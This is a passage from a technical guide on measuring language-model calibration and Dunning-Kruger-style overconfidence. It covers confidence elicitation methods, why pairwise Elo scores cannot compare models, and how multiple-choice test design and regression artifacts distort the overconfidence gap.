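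ECE ignores the direction of the error, but the paper also gives GPT-4o's average confidence and accuracy, so we can calculate the signed gap. When GPT-4o estimated its total after answering, the gap averaged 12 points on the MMLU subjects and 27 on the GPQA subjects. When it forecast its total, the gaps were 11 and 12. In a straight-line fit across the nine subjects, the gap grows by 4.9 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy with the estimate afterwards, but by only 2.2 points with the forecast. The intra-participant pattern is therefore more than twice as steep with the estimate afterwards, even though the questions are the same.

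A smaller test on open-ended questions shows an even larger difference. With a confidence stated next to each answer, GPT-4o had a gap of 3 points on 100 fairly easy questions and 56 points on 100 hard ones. Its forecasts were 1 point too high on the easy set and 11 points too low on the hard set. (One of the published figures must be wrong, because the paper gives an ECE of 6 for those hard questions and ECE can't be smaller than the gap. The forecast error is far below 56 points either way.)

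Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer dominates the process, so the model falls back on a standard confidence level, but they haven't tested this. Whatever the reason, anyone claiming that a model shows the effect has to specify when the researcher asked the model for its confidence.

In the same study, the researchers gave the models roles such as "expert", "layman" and "randomly chosen person". Confidence estimates were higher for experts and lower for laypeople, but the models' scores were about the same in every role. This result is weaker than it appears, because the confidence prompt described a person called A, who was an expert or a layman, and asked how many questions A could answer. A low estimate for a layman is a sensible reply to that question, and the mistake is comparing it with the score of a model that still has all its knowledge.

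The experiments on gender, race and age avoid this problem because their prompts used "you are" to assign the model a persona. Llama and Claude gave lower estimates when told they were women than when told they were men, again with little change in accuracy. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied.

### Option probabilities and repeated answers

A researcher can also measure confidence without asking the model for it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a multiple-choice prompt stops just before the answer letter, those probabilities show how strongly the model favours each letter. A script adds up the probabilities of tokens that stand for the same letter, such as "B" with and without a space. If the four options get 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the model's answer is the first option and its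 confidence is 0.70.

The evidence on whether token probabilities work better than asking the model for its confidence is mixed. For Llama-3-70B, Xu and colleagues got an average ECE of about 17 points from token probabilities and 27 from stated confidence. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found the reverse when a model judged which of two responses was better, with an average error of 27 points for token probabilities and 12 for stated confidence. When the token probabilities gave the first response an average 98% chance of winning, it won 61% of the time. The method suits models that answer immediately. If a model has already written out its reasoning and conclusion, the final letter mostly repeats that conclusion, so its probability is likely to be close to 1 whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

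Where a company doesn't reveal the probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times with some randomness and use agreement, the share of responses that give the most common answer, as the confidence figure. Ghosh and colleagues did this with ten samples per question. On 842 questions, agreement was about twice as good as stated confidence on a measure of how well each separates right answers from wrong ones, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was worse (0.07 against 0.04).

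With few samples, measuring confidence by agreement can produce a false Dunning-Kruger effect. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, so its confidence should also be 25%. But in ten random guesses, the most common option gets 42% of the guesses on average, so the model appears overconfident by 17 points. A model that knows the answer gives it all ten times and has no gap. Taking more samples reduces this error.

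A more basic limit is that a model can repeat a wrong answer as reliably as a right one. Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on one option and 1% on each of the other three. Its repeated answers will almost always match, but if the favoured option is wrong, its chance of answering correctly is 1%.

### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined whether training can teach a model to tell these two situations apart. They took ten open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) and trained them to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered medicine, a range of academic subjects and arithmetic. Accuracy on a question meant the probability the model gave to the correct option. For comparison, they calculated

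consistency = 1 − H / log k

where k is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. In the example of a model with 97% on one option, it is 0.88, whether that option is right or wrong.

Before training, the models' stated forecasts barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training set. Some of the improvement may come from the change in method. The untrained models had to write a percentage, and even the chat models received prompts without their usual chat format. The trained models had an added component that computed a number directly from their internal activity.

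Whether the models' confidence followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, which is similar to the harder multiplication and easy addition in the training set. On this test, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The medical test included topics that were not in the training set, such as eye and skin diseases, and the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was far too confident on many medical questions where it consistently chose a wrong option, and its confidence never fell below the 25% accuracy expected from guessing.

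Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on medicine or academic subjects. Across all the tests, the less a question resembled the training questions in meaning, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy. Yax and colleagues compare confidence that tracks accuracy to the judgment of an outside observer who has learned from experience which topics a model is good at. Confidence that tracks consistency is more like a reading of the model's own state, which is possible for any question but can't reveal a mistake the model makes consistently.

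This suggests one way the intra-participant version could arise. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answers in its weak domains, confidence that follows consistency will stay high while accuracy drops, widening the gap between them. The gap need not grow if the model's answers vary there, because confidence will drop too. Training a model to predict its accuracy could also create the pattern, since a model trained this way on Python but not on COBOL may judge itself well only on Python. All ten models were fairly small and none wrote out its reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

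### Comparing questions in pairs

The sixth method measures relative confidence by asking a model which of two answers it is more confident in. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) proposed it in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* because models tend to repeat the same few numbers when asked to state their confidence. A model may be able to choose between two answers even if it can't distinguish 85% confidence from 90%. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* later used this method alongside stated confidence.

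The model first answers every question. A script then pairs each question with several others at random. For each pair, it gives the model both questions, the model's own answers, and the prompt "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" The script treats each choice as the result of a match between the two questions.

To turn the results into scores, the script can use Elo, the rating system known from chess. Every question starts with a rating S of 1000. Before each match, the script calculates the expected chance that the eventual winner w beats the loser l:

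P(w) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_l − S_w)/K))

After the match, it updates both ratings:

S_w ← S_w + K × (1 − P(w))

S_l ← S_l − K × P(l), where P(l) = 1 − P(w)

The constant K, which was 400 in the standard settings, controls how far ratings move after each comparison. When two new questions, both rated 1000, are compared, each has a 50% chance of winning, so the winner rises to 1200 and the loser falls to 800. If the question rated 1200 then beats one rated 1000, it gains only 96 points, because its expected chance of winning was already 76%. If it loses, it drops 304 points and the other question gains 304.

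TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers developed for video games, keeps a mean and a variance for each question. The mean is the best estimate of the question's rating, and the variance measures how uncertain that estimate is. Each question starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 8.3. After a first match between two new questions, the winner's mean rises to about 29, the loser's falls to about 21, and both standard deviations drop to about 7.2. A question's mean moves more when the result is unexpected or its variance is large, and the mean after all matches is its final score.

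The last step for both systems is min-max scaling, which puts the scores between 0 and 1:

confidence of question i = (S_i − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

The lowest-rated question always gets 0 and the highest-rated always gets 1.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. Their main measure was a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. The pairwise method raised this figure by an average of 3.5 points over stated confidence, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.1 for Llama 3.1 405B. Its average gain over a method that combines several sampled answers and their stated confidences was 1.7 points, though Claude did very slightly worse with the pairwise method. On a second measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the sampling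 method did better for three of the five models.

GPT-4o's result fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when it saw only the two questions, without its own answers, and had to choose the more difficult one. Asking it to explain its choice didn't help.

All these results concern how a model ranks its answers by confidence. None shows that its average confidence matches its accuracy, and the overconfidence gap measures the difference between those two.

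### Why pairwise scores cannot compare models

In the Elo update, the winner gains K × (1 − P(w)) and the loser loses K × P(l). These amounts are equal because P(l) = 1 − P(w). Every match therefore leaves the sum of the ratings unchanged, and their mean stays at 1000 for every model, however many comparisons it makes. After scaling, the model's mean confidence is

PP = (1000 − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

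If the highest and lowest ratings are equally far from 1000, this is exactly 0.5. Three models with accuracies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 would then have overconfidence gaps of +0.2, 0 and −0.3. The weakest model looks overconfident and the strongest underconfident, and the correlation between gap and accuracy is −1. The result would be the same if all three models were perfectly calibrated, or if the weakest were the most underconfident.

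Changing the rating system doesn't solve the problem, because the comparisons don't record how confident a model is overall. Suppose one model is 90% sure of its first answer and 80% sure of its second, and another is 40% sure of its first and 10% sure of its second. Both will choose the first, so any system that uses only these choices must give the two models the same scores. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates models by having judges compare their responses, makes the general point that only differences between Elo ratings have meaning. In TrueSkill, the winner's gain and the loser's loss can differ when their variances differ, so the mean rating may drift a little from 25, but this drift is unrelated to the model's overall confidence.

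The scaled mean also depends on how the ratings are distributed, so it is not always 0.5. With a mean rating of 1000, it is 400/1400, or 0.29, if the ratings run from 600 to 2000, and 0.71 if they run from 0 to 1400. A few questions that lose nearly every comparison will therefore raise a model's apparent confidence, and a few that win nearly every comparison will lower it. Two models could get different means for this reason alone.

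The extreme ratings can also be unstable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Elo ratings depend on the order in which the system processes the matches, and that a large K makes them noisier. Researchers who use Elo ratings should at least recalculate them several times, shuffling the matches each time, and check how much the scaled mean changes.

Researchers can still use relative confidence to compare domains within one model. If the model compares Python questions with COBOL questions, the average rating for each language shows which one it is more confident about. Researchers can then check whether the languages rank in the same order by confidence as by accuracy. This works only if the pairs mix domains. If Python questions are compared only with each other, and COBOL questions likewise, both averages stay at 1000.

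Subtracting accuracy from these scores is unreliable even within one model. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 on Python and 0.5 on COBOL, and the average relative scores are 0.6 and 0.4. The differences are −0.3 and −0.1, so the model seems to rate itself more generously on COBOL. If the scores were 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the differences would be −0.1 and −0.3, and the model would seem to rate itself more generously on Python. In both cases the model ranks the two languages correctly. The distance between their scores depends on the scaling and on how consistent the model's choices are, so it can't show whether the model is more overconfident on COBOL.

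## Building and scoring the multiple-choice test

The overconfidence gap is confidence minus accuracy, so an error in measured accuracy distorts it as much as an equal error in measured confidence. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on what the model knows, but also on the number and order of the options, the wording of the wrong ones, and how the script handles replies it can't parse.

### What guessing does to the gap

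With k options, random guessing gets 1/k of the questions right on average. This chance level is 50% with two options, 25% with four and 10% with ten. A model that knows nothing about COBOL will still score about 25% on a four-option COBOL test. If it reports 25% confidence in each answer, its gap is zero and it is well calibrated despite its ignorance. If it reports 50%, the gap is 0.25, and at 90% the gap is 0.65.

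To estimate how much a model knows, researchers can subtract the lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy A is then

A = s + (1 − s)/k

and solving for s gives the correction for guessing:

s = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for chance turns a raw accuracy of 0.40 on four options into (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, rescaled people's scores in this way on puzzles with two possible solutions, so that chance became 0 and a perfect score 100. The formula is only approximate, because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of four options and then guesses will get 50% right, and its corrected score will be the same as if it knew a third of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest.

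The corrected score is useful for comparing skill across tests with different numbers of options. It should not be used to calculate the overconfidence gap if the model stated its probability of being correct, because that probability includes the chance of a lucky guess. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, make the same allowance for people. In their model of self-assessment, a person with perfect knowledge of her own results never estimates her chance of answering correctly as less than 1/N on a question with N options.

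Mixing the two scales creates overconfidence from nothing. A model that is right 40% of the time and says so has a gap of zero against its raw accuracy and 0.20 against its corrected accuracy. In general, the false gap is

A − s = (1 − A)/(k − 1)

With four options, correcting for guessing lowers measured accuracy by 0.03 at 90% accuracy, 0.20 at 40% and 0.25 at chance. Because the reduction grows as accuracy falls, comparing confidence with corrected accuracy would make a perfectly calibrated model appear to show the intra-participant version of the effect, and a group of such models the inter-participant version. Corrected accuracy is the right comparison only if the prompt asked how many answers the model knew without guessing.

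Domains with different numbers of options cause a related problem even when the researcher uses raw accuracy. Suppose a model knows half the answers in each of two domains, guesses the rest, and always reports 80% confidence. With two options per question it scores 75% and has a gap of 0.05, but with five it scores 60% and has a gap of 0.20. The model really is more overconfident on the five-option questions, but only because they have more options. If the harder subject had fewer options, this difference would hide a real effect.

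Michael and colleagues used question sets with two, four and five options, so their sets differ in format as well as in subject. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* does not state how many options its questions had, so it is hard to judge how close its lowest scores are to chance. The simplest way to remove differences in format is to delete wrong options at random until every question has the same number. Comparisons between models don't have this problem as long as all the models take the same test.

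### Distractors that attract confident errors

Test writers call the wrong options distractors. One question in the code-model study asks which data types have a dollar sign before the variable name in Perl. The answer is scalars, meaning single values. Almost no model would choose a distractor such as "comments", but "all variables" is true of PHP, so a model that confuses the two languages could choose it with high confidence.

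*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) measured how answer options affect accuracy and calibration. Six models answered 4,326 short factual questions, first without options and then with the correct answer shuffled among three distractors written by GPT-4o-mini. The last column below combines the published counts and percentages to show how many questions the models answered correctly without options but incorrectly with them.

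| Model | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, four options | ECE, free answer | ECE, four options | Correct free answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.45 | 0.04 | 137 of about 1,520 (9%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 81 of about 881 (9%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 109 of about 366 (30%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 67 of about 241 (28%) |
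| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 68 of about 237 (29%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.81 | 0.36 | 62 of about 207 (30%) |

Providing answer options lowered calibration error (ECE) by between 0.41 and 0.45 for every model, so it greatly affected how overconfident the models looked but barely changed the differences between them. A longer version of Chhikara's study, with nine models and three datasets, adds that large models can become worse calibrated on easier questions. This could be underconfidence, because ECE doesn't distinguish it from overconfidence.

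Tempting distractors seem to lower weak models' accuracy more, which would widen their gaps and favour the inter-participant version. When options were added, the four smaller models lost about three times as large a share of their correct free answers as GPT-4o did, though some of those answers may have been lucky. Chhikara concludes instead that distractors mislead larger models more, because among the questions where options changed the result, GPT-4o had the highest share of changes for the worse, but GPT-4o also had far more correct answers to lose.

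Within one model, distractors matter if their quality varies by domain. Tempting distractors in the COBOL questions and obviously wrong ones in the Python questions would imitate the intra-participant version of the effect, and the reverse would hide it. A researcher can check for this by counting how often the models choose each wrong option. If errors concentrate on one distractor per question in some domains but are spread across several in others, the researcher should rewrite the distractors for every domain using a single procedure and run the test again.

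### Wrong answer keys and badly written questions

A popular "wrong" answer is sometimes correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and some revised versions of them. Language models wrote the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The audit estimated that 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions have more than one correct option. In one question about the change in an atomic number, the keyed answer was "zero" and a distractor was "does not change".

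Key errors spread evenly over a test make the Dunning-Kruger effect harder to see. If a share e of the keys is wrong, and a model's own errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its measured accuracy is

(1 − e) × A + e × (1 − A)/(k − 1)

If the answer key is wrong on 10% of four-option questions, a model that is actually right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 40% of the time scores 38%. Even if both are perfectly calibrated, the first looks overconfident by 9 points and the second by only 2, because a wrong key lowers a model's score only on questions the model answers correctly. This bias reverses if the errors are concentrated in obscure domains, where fewer people can check the questions.

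Experts can find many of these errors by reviewing questions where several strong models confidently agree on an answer that the key marks wrong. They should also review a random sample of the answers marked right, because otherwise the corrections can only raise measured accuracy. For programming questions, running the code will often show which answer is correct.

Unclear wording has a similar effect. In the *BenchMarker* audit, ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two of 19 rules for writing exam questions, and 84% on the rest. Removing the flawed questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, which matters when comparing only a handful of models. However, the automatic judges that checked the rules made mistakes. The best single judge agreed with a human annotator on 82% of rule checks, and answering "no flaw" every time would have scored 74%.

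### The order of the options

Models often change their answers when the options are reordered. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions and rotated the options through every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, Qwen2.5-7B on 31% and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. Llama was also the least accurate, at 59%.

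Models also favour different answer positions. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid option D.

If the answer key is unbalanced, a model's tendency to pick one position distorts the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of the questions in each of two domains without guessing, and picks A for the rest. If A is correct for 40% of the questions in one domain and 10% in the other, it will score 76% and 64%. With the same stated confidence in both, it will look 12 points more overconfident in the second domain, though its knowledge of the two is equal. When models are compared, an unbalanced key lowers the scores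 of those that tend to pick a letter that is rarely correct. This affects weak models more because they guess more often.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to measure the bias directly by putting the correct answer in the same position for every question, then repeating the test for each of the other positions. For an ordinary test, a balanced key, in which the correct answer appears equally often in each position, removes most of the problem. In the study of pedagogical knowledge, a single run with a roughly balanced key gave a result very close to the average over all four positions.

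Averaging accuracy and confidence over all rotations is safer but takes k times as many queries. Researchers should first remove questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense at the top of a list. Hanna and Feng counted 78 such questions in their MMLU sample. Rotation also reveals some overconfidence without an answer key. If a model's choice changes at least once in four rotations, the model can be right in at most three of them, so 90% confidence in all four answers is too high.

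### Questions that a model can answer from the options alone

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed twelve models the answer options without the questions. Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. One item listed a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle and got the item wrong.

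A model that chooses the right answer without seeing the question is not necessarily cheating. The models often tried to infer the missing question, and on ARC their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where they then chose correctly and 9% of the cases where they chose wrongly. Inferring a question takes some of the knowledge that the question tests. The *BenchMarker* audit therefore counted an item as flawed only if the models solved it without inferring the question. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

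Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models with and without options. Their measure of what a model gains from the options, beyond its knowledge and random guessing, is equivalent to

E = A_MC − (A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k)

where A_MC is accuracy with options and A_FT is accuracy on free answers. For Chhikara's results this gives 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Llama 3 8B. Some of that gain is simply recognising a name that the model couldn't recall, which is a real if lesser kind of knowledge.

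Raman and colleagues found that large models gained substantially from the answer options when they could reason after seeing them. If these models' stated confidence does not rise as much as their accuracy, the gap between the two shrinks. Stronger models then look better calibrated, which imitates the Dunning-Kruger effect between models. Clues in the options can also imitate the effect within one model if they are mostly in its strong domains, or hide it if they are mostly in its weak ones. Giving the model the options without the questions, and reporting its scores separately for each domain, shows where the clues are.

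### Questions that the model saw in training

A model may have memorised a question and its answer, which would raise its accuracy on that question without making it any better at the subject. Memorisation would probably raise Python scores more than Ceylon scores, because Python exercises are common on the web and Ceylon exercises are rare. If the model is about equally confident in both languages, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy will be wider on Ceylon, and this will look like the intra-participant version of the effect. When models are compared with each other, a weak model that has memorised the test can look both skilled and well calibrated, which could hide the inter-participant version.

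The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. The *BenchMarker* audit found about 45% of its MMLU questions online, and models averaged 85% accuracy on those and 75% on the others. But in eight of the twelve benchmarks, accuracy was slightly lower on the questions found online. Being online is also only a rough sign that a question was in the training data, and widely copied questions may be easier anyway.

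Researchers can compare the gap on questions found online with the gap on other questions from the same domain. A better check is to write new questions after the models' training has ended and see whether the pattern across domains still holds.

### Replies that the script cannot score

A model may refuse to answer, hit its token limit while reasoning, or write out an option's text when the scoring script accepts only a letter. Many scripts mark all of these as wrong. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right with 85% confidence, but the script can't parse 30% of its replies in one domain. Measured accuracy there drops to 56%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy rises from 5 to 29 percentage points.

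Such failures can look like a Dunning-Kruger effect, both within one model and between models. Hard questions need longer reasoning, so cut-off replies are likely to cluster in a model's weak domains. Small models may also have more trouble following a required format, which would make weak models look overconfident.

Accuracy well below chance is a warning sign that the scoring may be wrong. Random guessing on 1,500 four-option questions will almost always score between 22% and 28%. Ghosh and Panday report that Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on such a test at 92% confidence, and the first thing to check with a result like that is the scoring. A script that counts options from zero when the key counts from one can push a score below chance, but so can unusually misleading distractors. Reading fifty raw replies will usually show the cause. A score above chance doesn't prove that the scoring works, since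 the model in the example above still got 56%.

Leaving out unreadable replies causes a different bias. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered readably, which cut their set of law-school logic questions from 230 to 86. If long reasoning made many of the replies unreadable, the remaining questions are probably easier than the original set. Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 replies containing hedges such as "I'm not sure", and these may have been among the least confident answers in the study.

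Hanna and Feng report accuracy both over all questions and over readable replies only. To test for the Dunning-Kruger effect, researchers should calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy from the same set of readable replies. They should also publish the number of refusals, cut-offs and unreadable replies for each model and domain. If one domain has many failures, they should raise the token limit or improve the script.

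### Which questions to ask, and how many

In the early 1990s, Gigerenzer and another psychologist, Peter Juslin, argued that much of the overconfidence researchers had measured came from their choice of misleading questions. Someone asked which of two German cities is larger might pick the one with a football team in the top division. That rule works for most pairs, and the person's confidence reflects how often it works. But a question writer looking for interesting pairs will pick too many exceptions. The same confidence would be about right on pairs drawn at random.

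Makers of language model benchmarks often go further and deliberately remove questions that are easy for models. MMLU-Pro was built this way, and the items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, were filtered to be hard for models. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence each and gets 800 right. If the benchmark's maker discards half of those 800, the model will score 400 out of 600, or 67%, and look 13 points overconfident. Filtering some domains and not others can therefore imitate or hide a Dunning-Kruger effect within one model. Filtering with one company's models lowers the scores of that company's models most, which distorts comparisons between models.

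Misleading questions can't explain all the overconfidence on hard material. In LifeEval, a test built by Michael and colleagues, a model predicts a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities come from official life tables, so question writers can't skew the test by choosing exceptions. The models' average confidence was 34% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

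To limit selection effects, researchers can define a population of questions for each domain, such as all questions about a programming language posted on a help site in one year, and draw from it at random. If they have to use an existing benchmark, they should look for an unfiltered version.

The test also needs enough questions in each domain. The standard error of an accuracy A measured on n questions is √(A(1 − A)/n). The code-model study had 90 questions on Ceylon and 1,000 on most of its languages. With 90 questions, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points at 50% accuracy and ±6 points at 90% accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the margins are about ±3 and ±2 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy is also uncertain as a result, so a measured gap of 0.15 on Ceylon could easily be a true gap of 0.05 or 0.25. Rotating the options of 90 questions four times doesn't produce 360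 independent questions, because the subject matter is the same each time.

### Free answers and code generation

The code-model study used multiple choice because it allows precise measurement of correctness and confidence. Free-form answers are hard to get right by guessing and don't come with options that give clues, but someone has to judge whether each one is correct. Chhikara used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found good agreement with three people on 100 answers. When each model judged its own answers, GPT-4o's measured accuracy rose only from 35.1% to 36.8%, but Llama 3 8B's nearly doubled, from 4.8% to 9.3%. Lenient self-marking by weak models would shrink the measured gap between their confidence and accuracy and hide a Dunning-Kruger effect between models, so every model needs the same outside judge.

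Overconfidence also occurs when questions don't list answer options. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models rate an answer more highly when the prompt presents it as their own rather than the user's. This held for multiple-choice questions and for an open-ended version of MMLU, where the difference in confidence reached 19.6%.

For code generation, a script can score a program objectively by running it on test cases, but a program may pass weak tests and still be wrong, or fail because of one misplaced character. Confidence is also harder to define. 80% confidence in a program could mean that the approach is probably right, that the code will probably run, or that it will probably pass unseen tests. Barkan and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by asking for the probability of solving the task. The code-model study also tested code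 generation, in eight languages, and describes the effect there as much weaker. However, the rank correlations it uses to measure the effect are close, at 0.73 for code generation and 0.78 for multiple choice.

A compromise is to let the model work out an answer before it sees the options. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores stayed a good guide to free-answer performance when models reasoned only before seeing the options. But results varied by model when Hanna and Feng had models answer freely and then matched each answer to an option. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy hardly changed and its choices became more stable, while Qwen2.5-7B lost six points of accuracy and became no more stable. Using this format to compare models would therefore lower some models' scores more than others'.

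## Why low scorers look overconfident by arithmetic alone

Even a well-built test with a correct answer key can produce a Dunning-Kruger pattern, because the overconfidence gap has the score inside it. Suppose that perceived performance (PP) rises with actual performance (AP) along a straight line:

PP = a + b × AP

The slope b is the number of points of confidence that go with one extra point of accuracy. Subtracting AP from both sides gives the gap:

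PP − AP = a + (b − 1) × AP

If confidence changes by b points for each point of accuracy, the gap (confidence minus accuracy) changes by b − 1 points. When b is 1, the gap is the same at every level of accuracy. When b is less than 1, confidence falls more slowly than accuracy, so the gap widens as accuracy falls. If confidence is flat, b is 0 and each point of accuracy lost adds a full point to the gap. The gap does not widen if confidence falls at least as fast as accuracy, which requires b to be 1 or more.

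The arithmetic is the same whether the points on the line are domains or models. In the earlier example, a model's confidence fell by 10 points from Python to COBOL while its accuracy fell by 43, so b is 10/43, or 0.23, and the gap has a slope of −0.77. For three models with accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90% and average confidences of 85%, 88% and 91%, b is 0.15 and the gaps are 35, 18 and 1 points.

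Real data scatter around the line, but the relation still holds exactly for the slopes that an ordinary least-squares regression fits. In such a regression

b = r × (s_PP / s_AP)

where r is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, and s_PP and s_AP are their standard deviations. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, warn against confusing a correlation below 1 with a slope below 1. For language models, the ratio of the two spreads can matter more than the correlation. Suppose a model's confidence ranks its domains almost perfectly (r = 0.95) but has a standard deviation of only 3 points, while its accuracy has one of 15. Then b is 0.19, and the correlation between the gap and accuracy is −0.997. Nobody who saw only that last figure would guess that the model's confidence picks out its weak domains so well.

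The correlation between the gap and accuracy also doesn't show how large the effect is. If confidence rises with accuracy at a slope of b = 0.9 and there is no scatter, the correlation is −1, even though a 40-point fall in accuracy widens the gap by only 4 points. If confidence is flat, the correlation is also −1, but the same fall widens the gap by 40 points.

If a model's true accuracy on COBOL is 50% and it states 95% confidence, it is overconfident by 45 points, and someone who trusts its COBOL answers will be misled. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (Economics from the Top Down, 2022) therefore goes too far in concluding that the whole effect amounts to correlating a variable with itself. The repeated variable makes a negative slope easy to get, but the gap is still real. The important question is why b came out below 1.

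Critics usually attribute low scorers' apparent overconfidence to "regression to the mean", a label that Replication Index, a blog about statistics in psychology, blames for much confusion. The label covers at least two causes, luck in the scores and self-estimates that vary too little with ability. The limits of the scale are a third cause. These causes need separate treatment because a researcher testing a language model can remove the luck but can't make the model's self-estimates vary more with its ability.

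### Luck in the score

Any score on a finite test is partly luck. A test may happen to include the few COBOL questions that a model can answer, or several blind guesses may be right. If researchers use the same score to identify weak domains and to calculate the gap, luck affects both. Bad luck lowers AP and raises PP − AP by the same amount, so the model looks weaker and more overconfident in that domain than it is. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an article by Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala in The Psychologist, calls this reuse of the score "double dipping".

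To see how large the distortion is, write the measured score as AP = T + e, where T is the true accuracy over all possible questions and e is luck. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

λ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

Suppose confidence follows true accuracy with slope β and isn't affected by luck. The true slope of the gap between confidence and accuracy is β − 1, but a regression on measured scores gives βλ − 1, where λ is the share of score variance that isn't luck. This is too negative by β(1 − λ). Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017) derive the same bias in slightly different notation in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*. In their example, half the variance in scores is luck, and the regression gives a slope of −0.5 even though skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

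Luck shrinks as a test gets longer. Near 50% accuracy, the variance of e is about 0.25/n for n questions. If the true accuracies of a model's domains have a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected slopes are:

| Questions per domain | Reliability | Gap slope, confidence keeps pace (β = 1) | Gap slope, confidence half keeps pace (β = 0.5) | Gap slope, flat confidence (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
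| 20 | 0.64 | −0.36 | −0.68 | −1 |
| 90 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.55 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.51 | −1 |
| No luck at all | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |

A perfectly calibrated model appears to have a moderate Dunning-Kruger effect when tested on 20 questions per domain, but almost none when tested on 1,000. Researchers can give a model 1,000 questions in each of several domains, which they can rarely do with people. Luck distorts the results of well-calibrated models the most. It doesn't distort those of a model with flat confidence, because the slope of its overconfidence against its score is already −1.

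Reliability also depends on how much the participants differ, so it is lower when models are similar in strength. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05, a 100-question test has a reliability of about 0.5, meaning that about half of the variance in their scores is due to chance.

The formula assumes that participants can't tell how lucky they were. Feld and colleagues point out that people who judge themselves after a test may know some of this, such as whether they had revised the right topics, but not whether their guesses were right. A model that states its confidence in each answer is in a similar position. If the test happens to contain many questions it can answer, its average confidence may rise with its score, which would make the bias smaller than in the table.

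### Flat estimates and general optimism

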